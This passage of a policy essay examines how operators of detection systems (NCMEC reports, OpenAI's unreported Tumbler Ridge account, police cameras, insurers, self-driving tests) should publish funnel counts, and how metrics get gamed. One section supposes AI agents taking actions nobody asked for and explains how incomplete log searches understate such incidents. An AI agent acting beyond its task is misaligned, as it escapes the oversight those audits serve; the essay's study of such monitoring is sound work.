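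- 12,000 from other companies' training data
- 7,000 of people generating or possessing AI-made material
- 3,000 of other kinds, such as abusive chats

The annual report also gives a figure of 182,000 for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made material, which is the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000. The 145,000 reports without a prompt make up four fifths of that total, and they are weaker evidence of what the user was trying to make. The smaller numbers still show a serious and growing problem, and they are much more useful to a legislator than the 1.5 million figure.

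### How many reports the police can use

Police handle the next stage, and Germany publishes more about it than most countries. Germany received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 (52%) were criminally relevant under German law, according to a joint statement by the interior ministry, the federal police (BKA) and the government's commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). A parliamentary paper (Bundestag, 2025) gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023 and describes this too as somewhat more than half. But Germany told the European Commission that it had received 180,287 reports that year, which would make the share slightly less than half.

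The head of the BKA said his officers had passed cases to the authorities in the German states 16,000 times, or once for every 13 reports received, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. The other reports were not necessarily mistakes, because several may concern one suspect and others may lack the data to trace anybody.

Meister (2026) writes in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day in June 2026, about half of them not criminally relevant. Meister and Donata Vogtschmidt, the opposition MP who obtained the figures, call these false reports, but "not criminally relevant" is a broader category. If a picture is illegal in the United States and legal in Germany, the software correctly found what American law required the company to report. That distinction may not matter much to the person in the picture or the person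 whose files an officer opened.

The BKA had warned that reports would fall drastically once an EU law that let companies scan private messages expired on 3 April 2026. The monthly number fell slightly, within its usual range, because several large companies kept scanning on other legal grounds. Meister concludes that the law was unnecessary, but the figures support that only while those grounds remain valid and the companies choose to continue.

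These reports come from every kind of online service, so the German 52% can't be applied to OpenAI or Anthropic. NCMEC does publish one judgement about individual companies, a list of those that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and, in more than half of them, left out the information needed to work out where the offence took place. The list includes Character Technologies and X.AI, which both run chatbots, and Amazon's AI division, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. NCMEC adds that X.AI and Amazon improved in early 2026.

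Figures for the rest of Europe are harder to interpret. According to the European Commission, the member states did not indicate how many reports were fit for investigation. Belgium appears to be an exception in the Commission's own table, because it switched in 2024 to counting only actionable reports. It gave 4,284 for that year, while NCMEC's figure for Belgium was 26,752. For Poland in 2022, NCMEC counted 235,310 reports and the Polish authorities counted 145.

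Denmark's figures show why it matters to track what happens to reports after they are received. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of reports Denmark received rose by 44%, from 7,556 to 10,918, while the number of cases police opened fell by 15%, from 2,474 to 2,097. The additional reports may have been duplicates or contained too little information to use, or the police may have had too few staff to handle them. The number of reports alone would suggest that abuse was rising fast.

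The companies' error rates are also hard to compare because each company calculated its rate differently. Google counted the flags that reviewers rejected as a share of all flags, Meta counted restored items as a share of all items it had acted on, and LinkedIn counted reversals as a share of appeals. The Commission printed the results in one table, with the methods alongside.

The Commission concluded that the data were "insufficient" to settle whether the scanning was proportionate, but added that nothing indicated it was disproportionate. That lack of indications is weak support for the scanning, because a system that hardly anybody measures will produce few indications of any kind. The Commission's better argument is that police identified thousands of children in those years, and that nobody should set a minimum number of rescued children to justify the scanning. But the largest national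 count, Germany's 19,344 children in 2024, includes cases that had nothing to do with the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC's reports and found six that year, from 18,276 reports. The reports may have mattered more to those six children than any statistic could show, but the figure is still relevant to deciding how many people's messages to scan.

### The account that OpenAI banned but did not report

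In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for violating the company's policy. Staff reviewed the account, banned it and considered telling the police, but decided not to. The user later carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

Ann O’Leary (2026) explained the company's reasoning to the Canadian government in *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*. OpenAI's threshold for a referral at the time was "credible and imminent planning", and reviewers had not seen any. Some months before the letter, the company consulted experts on mental health, behaviour and policing and made the criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and regular checks of its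 software's thresholds. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI still required a risk to be imminent and credible, but repeated that the user need not spell out a plan.

In a funnel, the case would appear as one flag, one review and one ban. Each was correct under OpenAI's rules, so the case would improve the company's precision. The decision that mattered was whether to refer the person after the ban, and OpenAI publishes nothing about that step. Even a published total of referrals would not have revealed the decision, because it would not count people the company chose not to report.

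The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT either. After the police released the user's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for detecting returning users had missed. A count of banned accounts would have included the first account even though the same person kept using the service.

The letter doesn't include the number of other users who had written similar things and hurt nobody. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers overlooked an obvious danger or made a reasonable choice among hundreds of similar cases. Nobody knows whether calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

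### What a lower threshold would cost

Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts in a year for violent content, and ten of them belong to people who will later attack someone. The table compares two invented rules for deciding which accounts to refer to the police.

| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred | 200 | 5,000 |
| Future attackers referred | 4 | 8 |
| Future attackers missed | 6 | 2 |
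| Other people referred | 196 | 4,992 |
| Precision | 2% | 0.16% |

Under the loose rule, the company would report four more attackers to the police, along with 4,796 more people who would have harmed nobody, or about 1,200 for each additional attacker. These people would include novelists, angry teenagers and people who told a chatbot something they would not have told anyone else.

Supporters of a looser rule can reply that preventing a school shooting justifies a visit from an officer, and for some visits that is true. Other visits will frighten a person in a mental health crisis or end in a confrontation. Police also have limited time, and a force that receives 5,000 names may examine each one less carefully than it would have examined 200. Amazon's reports to NCMEC are an extreme example of what happens when a sender sets a loose threshold and leaves the sorting to somebody else. Over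 time, people in distress may also stop confiding in a service that might report them.

OpenAI could measure part of this trade-off with records it may already hold. It could apply the new criteria to every account it banned for violence in 2025 and publish how many it would now refer to police. The change has little downside if the number is 50, but if it is 50,000, Canadian ministers and the public would want to know that before asking for a still lower threshold. The company could also ask police forces what became of a sample of its referrals. If no violence followed, though, the referral might have prevented it or there might have been no threat, the same ambiguity as with an uneventful patrol in Plainfield.

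### Incidents caused by AI agents

A company has to check the conduct of its AI agents as well as its users. An agent carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser, and may do something nobody asked for. To learn how often this happens, the company has to search the records of past runs, and the results form another funnel.

Suppose a company has a million runs on record. Software searches 200,000 of them and flags 400, and staff confirm eight incidents. Reporting "eight incidents in a million runs" would be wrong, because the software didn't search the other 800,000. The rate among the searched runs is at least one in 25,000, since the software may have missed some incidents. If the company plants 50 runs with known misconduct and the software finds 25 of them, the best estimate is 16 incidents among the searched runs. If the company chose the 200,000 because they looked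 risky, the rate can't be applied to the remaining runs.

A short time from action to discovery can also be misleading. If six of the eight incidents were discovered within a day and two after 60 days, the median is at most one day, which hides the two cases in which outsiders went longest without a warning. Incidents that nobody has found yet aren't counted, so a company that searches poorly can report a very short detection time. With so few incidents, a company can list each one with the dates of the action, its discovery and the notice to those affected, along with the action's effect on them.

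## Designing a reporting duty that has consequences

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which worldwide counts to publish, and London's police choose the columns in their own log. A law can make those choices instead. It has to define each count precisely enough that any two operators would report it the same way, and someone has to act when a report is late or wrong.

### A minimum table

The form below would suit most systems. The example entries are for software that a fictional housing agency uses to look for overpaid rent subsidies. Each row covers the claims the software scored from January to March 2026 and shows what had happened to them by 30 September.

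| Stage | Count | What the agency counts | Unresolved | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processed | 400,000 | Claims, however often the software scored them | – | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Flagged | 2,000 | Claims with at least one score above the threshold | – | 800 | 1,200 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | Flagged claims that an official read before any action | 100 | 750 | 1,150 |
| Acted on | 600 | Claims whose payment the agency suspended | 0 | 300 | 300 |
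| Confirmed right | 500 | Flagged claims that documents showed to be overpaid | 300, shared with the next row | 150 | 350 |
| Confirmed wrong | 1,200 | Flagged claims that documents showed to be correct | See above | 550 | 650 |
| Appealed | 120 | Suspensions that the claimant contested | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Corrected | 180 | Suspended payments that the agency restored in full | 50 | 110 | 70 |

Three facts go below the table because they don't belong to any single row. The agency raised the threshold from 70 to 80 on 15 February because reviewers could not keep up. The restored payments had been stopped for a median of 24 days and a maximum of 131. Staff also checked a random sample of 2,000 unflagged claims and found 6 overpaid.

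The agency could advertise an accuracy of about 99.3%, but an outsider can work out more from this table. Precision is between 25% and 40%, depending on how the 300 unresolved claims are decided. The random check suggests the software missed about 1,200 overpayments, so its recall is roughly 30% to 40%, or 16% to 65% after allowing for the size of the sample. Claimants under 30 were 4.7 times as likely as older ones to have a payment stopped and later restored, but they filed half as many appeals. A reader who had only the appeals would have guessed that older claimants had the bigger problem.

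### Duties that exist already

No law yet requires such a table. Five existing or approaching duties each cover part of it.

| Duty | What it covers | Who checks | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: monitoring after release | Performance data, kept in the supplier's files | National regulators | Set by member states | Guidance due by September 2027 |
| EU AI Act: yearly reports on biometric identification | Police use of the software, with no list of counts | National regulators | Fines, which may not reach public bodies | Applies from December 2027 |
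| US rule for health insurers | Approvals, denials, appeals won, response times | The agency follows up complaints | Case by case | First figures out in March 2026 |
| New York City's POST Act | A written policy for each technology, and audits of facial recognition | The police inspector general | None in the 2025 amendment | In force |
| UK algorithm register | A description of each tool | Nobody independent | None | In force as government policy |

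The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, hiring and welfare, to collect performance data for as long as the systems are in use. The data goes into the supplier's monitoring system, not to the public (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). The requirement also excludes police data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings.

Police forces that identify people from recorded images have a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to report each year to the market regulator and the data protection authority. These reports again exclude sensitive operational data, and one report may cover several deployments. The article doesn't require any particular counts, so a force could arguably comply by giving its total number of searches. Under the European Commission's *Recital 36*, police should notify the regulators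 of every use of live identification, and the regulators should report yearly to the Commission.

A law amending the AI Act moved the start of most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the law to 27 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus* lists the monitoring duty as already applying to suppliers of AI in certain regulated products, but the requirements they are supposed to monitor those products against do not start until August 2028.

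Several countries had still not appointed all their regulators by the summer. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), member states thought there was little practical experience by which to judge even the parts of the Act already in force. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* lists a lower maximum for misleading a regulator. But each member state decides how far fines apply to its own public bodies, so a police force may face none.

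Many American health insurers require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment, and they increasingly use AI in the process. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has already required insurers in its programmes to publish their 2025 figures on these requests by 31 March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the figures from the largest companies. Medicare Advantage insurers, which run private plans for Medicare members, denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of appealed denials. Insurers selling through the federal marketplace denied 18% of standard requests and reversed 43% of appealed denials.

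These figures are percentages without counts, so an insurer that approved 0% of appeals may have rejected a thousand or received none. The appeal rules may explain part of the gap in reversals. Medicare Advantage plans must send every denial they uphold to an independent reviewer, and the health department's inspector general has suggested that this leads them to review appeals more carefully. The figures also combine decisions by software with decisions by staff. A bill in Congress would separate the two for Medicare Advantage.

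JD Supra reports that CMS monitors complaints but does not collect the figures itself. The American Medical Association complained in *On prior auth, CMS responds to AMA concerns* that many disclosures were hard to find or understand, and KFF could not find one large insurer's marketplace figures at all. CMS revised its guidance in July, and its *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting Overview Template* now "highly" recommends counts alongside percentages. An April proposal, summarised by CMS (2026), would make the counts compulsory and add the denials that insurers upheld on appeal. WEDI's *CMS-0062 Proposals in the FY2027 CMS IPPS Final Rule* reports that CMS finalised some technical standards from the same package in August. The new metrics were still only a proposal in late September, according to CMS's *Prior Authorization API*.

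New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. The policy describes capabilities, safeguards and possible effects on protected groups, but contains no funnel counts. The New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package to Strengthen Transparency* (2025) announced three further laws, one of which requires biannual audits of facial recognition, with the results posted online. Another, the Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* (2025), gave the police 270 days to bring old policies up to standard, but its text contains no penalty for missing that deadline.

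Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, contains central government's descriptions of its own tools, including the Universal Credit advances model. Entries do not have to include regular counts, and police forces are not required to take part. The Home Office consulted on a planned law on police facial recognition from December 2025 to February 2026, but for now forces choose what to publish.

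The AI Act's registration rules contain the most useful sanction in any of these laws. A public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the EU's register must not use that system. A reporting law could similarly require the operator to switch the system off if the table is more than 60 days late or an inspector finds it materially wrong, and to keep it off until the problem is fixed. Losing the cameras would matter more to a police commander than a fine, which only moves public money around.

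Definitions also need some flexibility. Davy criticises the EU's Digital Services Act for writing its metrics into the statute, which makes them slow to revise when faults emerge. CMS kept its template out of statute and improved it within months, but insurers don't have to use it. A law could name the seven stages and let a regulator issue binding definitions. After each change, operators would report under both the old and new definitions for one period.

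### Better figures from the same system

Once a number has consequences, operators have a reason to improve it, and changing the system is often the hardest way to do that.

| Change | Figure that improves | Sign in the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Precision | Fewer right flags, and more missed cases in the random check |
| Add easy targets to the watchlist | Share of alerts that are right | Wrong alerts rise in number while their share falls |
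| Relabel outcomes | Any rate that uses the outcome | One category shrinks on a certain date and another grows to match |
| Move decisions to an uncounted stage | Error and complaint rates | Fewer cases enter the funnel although the underlying activity has not fallen |

Suppose that 300 of the housing agency's 500 correct flags came from the 1,500 it raised before the threshold changed, and 200 from the 500 it raised afterwards. Its confirmed precision would have doubled from 20% to 40%, while the number of overpayments it found would have fallen by a third. The change may still have been sensible, since far fewer innocent claimants had to produce documents, but readers can judge that only if the table gives the date of the change.

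A longer watchlist can lower the share of alerts that are wrong while increasing their number. Suppose a police force has 100 alerts, of which 10 are wrong. It then adds several thousand local people who must obey court conditions, and gets 900 more correct alerts and 10 more wrong ones. The share of wrong alerts falls from 10% to 2%, but twice as many passers-by have been stopped or looked at by mistake. Listing alerts by the reason each person was on the watchlist would show where the lower error rate came from.

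Insurers can also lower their denial rates by requiring approval for routine treatments that they almost always grant. KFF found in an earlier study that Medicare Advantage insurers with more requests per member denied a smaller share of them, so denials per member were about the same. Denials per 1,000 members would therefore be a fairer comparison than the denial rate. The denial rate can also make a well-behaved insurer look worse. Some insurers exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve, which reduces paperwork but also removes those easy approvals from the figures and raises the insurer's denial rate.

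In 2023 the New York police described newly announced tools as "enhancements" of existing technology, for which the POST Act does not require 90 days' notice, City & State (2023) reported. The inspector general's office, OIG-NYPD, found that the department had issued no new policy for any of five tools, including a robot dog and a GPS tracker. Critics saw this as evasion, but the inspector general judged that the label was right for four of the five, though their paperwork was incomplete, and that only the robot dog needed its own policy. Much of the loophole was in the law itself, and the 2025 amendment narrows it by treating a technology as new if it differs in function, giving cameras on autonomous robots as an example.

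### Self-driving cars in California

The best-known case of a published metric going wrong is California's count of self-driving car "disengagements". The state required companies testing these vehicles to report each time the technology failed or safe operation required the test driver to take over. Each company decided which takeovers met that definition. Google said in its first report that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, but it counted 341 disengagements between September 2014 and November 2015.

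Newspapers ranked self-driving car companies by their disengagement rates. In 2018 the Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement per 206 miles. A year later it reported one per 18,050 miles, which put it ahead of Waymo, Google's sister company, at one per 13,219. Better software alone is very unlikely to explain a nearly 90-fold gain in a year, but easier routes or a narrower reading of the definition of a disengagement could produce one. Even if the two companies' rates were comparable, Baidu had too few disengagements to show that it was ahead. Its six disengagements in 108,300 miles are statistically compatible with any rate from one per 8,300 miles to one per 49,000, and Waymo's rate is well inside that range.

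Tesla reported few or no autonomous test miles in most years. It classed the software its customers used as driver assistance, which the rule did not cover. The classification had a legal basis, since a human driver remained responsible, but it left one of the largest fleets on the road out of the state's figures.

The metric's worse fault was that it penalised caution. A company could report fewer takeovers if its test drivers waited to see what the car would do instead of grabbing the wheel early. California could have asked companies to report every takeover with their reason for it, and had an outsider reclassify a random sample. Readers would then have seen the thousands of routine takeovers alongside the 341 reported ones.

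### Does publication change what operators do?

Chicago's inspector general and New York's comptroller both found that police confirmed around one in ten gunshot detection alerts as a gun crime or a shooting. Chicago kept the system for three years after its 2021 audit. Brandon Johnson promised to end the contract when he ran for mayor in 2023, and did so in September 2024 against the wishes of most of the city council. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's Oversight of ShotSpotter Technology* (2024) advised against renewing that city's contract without a fuller evaluation, but the police disagreed and renewed it that December.

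The audit probably helped Johnson's case, but it had not persuaded his predecessor, so an election explains Chicago's decision better than the number does. It also mattered that a politician who had campaigned on the question made the decision in Chicago, while the department that used the system made it in New York. When the comptroller asked the New York police to adopt more meaningful performance standards, they had one fair complaint, that nobody had recommended any.

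Durham, North Carolina, had a better arrangement because it had researchers at Duke University evaluate ShotSpotter before it decided whether to extend the contract. According to the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024), the city ran the system as a 12-month pilot. Of 52 incidents in which somebody was wounded or killed, the system sent an alert for 26, while residents called 911 about 50. It also led to arrests in seven additional incidents and to police collecting evidence in 71. The council voted in March 2024 not to extend the contract, arguing that the data did not justify the cost or the potential harm.

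The evaluation may not have decided the vote, since its results were mixed enough to support either outcome. Portland, Oregon, had dropped its plan for a gunshot detection pilot in June 2023 without any local results, so some cities were evidently turning against the technology regardless of their own counts.

The POST Act provides stronger evidence, because the same police department faced first publicity and then a deadline. The inspector general made 15 recommendations in 2022, and the police rejected many of them. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) reports that after the department rewrote its policies in February 2026, three of the rejected recommendations were fully in place, three were partly in place, and the police had accepted two more in principle. NYPD's *POST Act* page dates a final policy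 to 4 February, about when the 270-day deadline expired. The timing suggests that the deadline prompted the changes, though a new mayor, who took office in January, may also have helped.

When the council changed the law, it cited gaps that the earlier audits had found. Publishing the audits therefore had an effect, but slowly and through a body that could give orders. The watchdog's own score also needs careful reading. The watchdog had asked for quarterly updates on new technology and received them twice a year, but it marked that recommendation as fully implemented because the law requires no more.

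Massachusetts is the clearest example of a link between reported data and a policy decision. In 2025 the state made insurers in its private market submit numbers for each type of treatment. It published an analysis, said it meant to use the data for future guidance, and then banned prior approval for a wide range of services. Some of these, such as physical therapy, were among the most requested and had high approval rates, so requiring prior approval had achieved the least there. The federal figures could not have supported that decision because they combine all treatments.

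Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied disclosure rules outside AI in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They concluded that such rules work when the information reaches people in time for a decision they were already making, and when the disclosing organisation notices their response. Reporting at contract renewal fits these conditions well, but posting a PDF on a police website at no particular time does not.

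In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader used better data and could not reproduce a famous result in this literature, that restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County reduced food-borne illness. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie had estimated in 2003 that the grades, introduced in 1998, cut hospital admissions for such illness by 20%. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before the grades were introduced, and illness then also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

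Disclosure can also do harm. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, doctors favoured healthier patients, and sicker ones did worse as a result. An operator under pressure to reduce wrong flags could similarly stop looking for difficult cases, which is another reason to require the random check.

Nobody has tested compulsory funnel reporting for AI in a randomised trial. Some operators change course because they measure, whether or not they publish the results. Essex Police, for example, paused its cameras months before the public heard about it. A government introducing a reporting duty for, say, 40 police forces could randomly choose half of them to start a year early, then compare wrongful stops in the two groups. The late starters would have to keep the same records privately during that year to make the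 comparison possible.

### Objections

Most of the cost would come from investigating cases. At £22 a review, roughly what British councils spent on each correct housing benefit claim, the housing agency's random check of 2,000 claims would cost £44,000. That would about double what it spends on reviews, so a small agency might do the check once a year or share a sample with others using the same software. Random checks don't work for very rare conditions. If one account in a million belongs to a future attacker, no affordable random sample is likely to find one, and the operator will have to admit that its recall is unknown.

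Publishing statistics about small groups can expose individuals. Neighbours could identify the person behind "one woman over 70, wrongly stopped in Catford on Tuesday". Operators can combine months or districts until the numbers are larger, and replace counts under five with a symbol. They then have to hide a second number in the same row, or readers could work out the first by subtraction. Inspectors can still see the full figures. Recording ethnicity or health is also intrusive, and the amended AI Act allows it for detecting bias only where strictly necessary, but doesn't require it. No technique fully removes the conflict between privacy and disclosure, because serious errors are often few. For example, a strict rule against publishing small numbers would have hidden London's "eight of ten" figure.

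Public reports can be designed to give offenders little help. Yearly totals reveal little about how to avoid detection. A fraudster who knows the threshold can try to stay below it, so an operator can publish the date and direction of a threshold change but give the score itself only to the inspector. New York's amendment is a good model for handling secrets. The police may withhold a product's name if publishing it would endanger people or an active investigation, but they must give the public a specific reason. The inspector still gets the name and may say that the police were wrong to withhold it. These protections are inadequate when a system has very few targets. If software watches for one gang, its members can learn even from a late report of zero alerts that they have not been seen. Confidential reporting is then the best available option, and the public has to trust the inspector.

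Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, welcomed the 2025 laws but warned that "transparency will never be enough to stop these abuses". A police force can cite its published figures as proof that someone is watching, even though nobody has the power to stop it. Setting a consequence in advance partly solves this problem. For example, the housing agency's law could require officials to confirm every flag before stopping a payment if more than a quarter of suspensions turn out to be wrong. The agency restored 180 of 600 suspended payments, or 30%, so the rule would take effect at once.

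That answer will not satisfy people who think a government should not scan every face in a high street, however few mistakes it makes. They object to the first row of the table, and better numbers in the other rows do not address their objection. Only a legislature can decide whether the scanning should happen, and it should decide that before debating the form.
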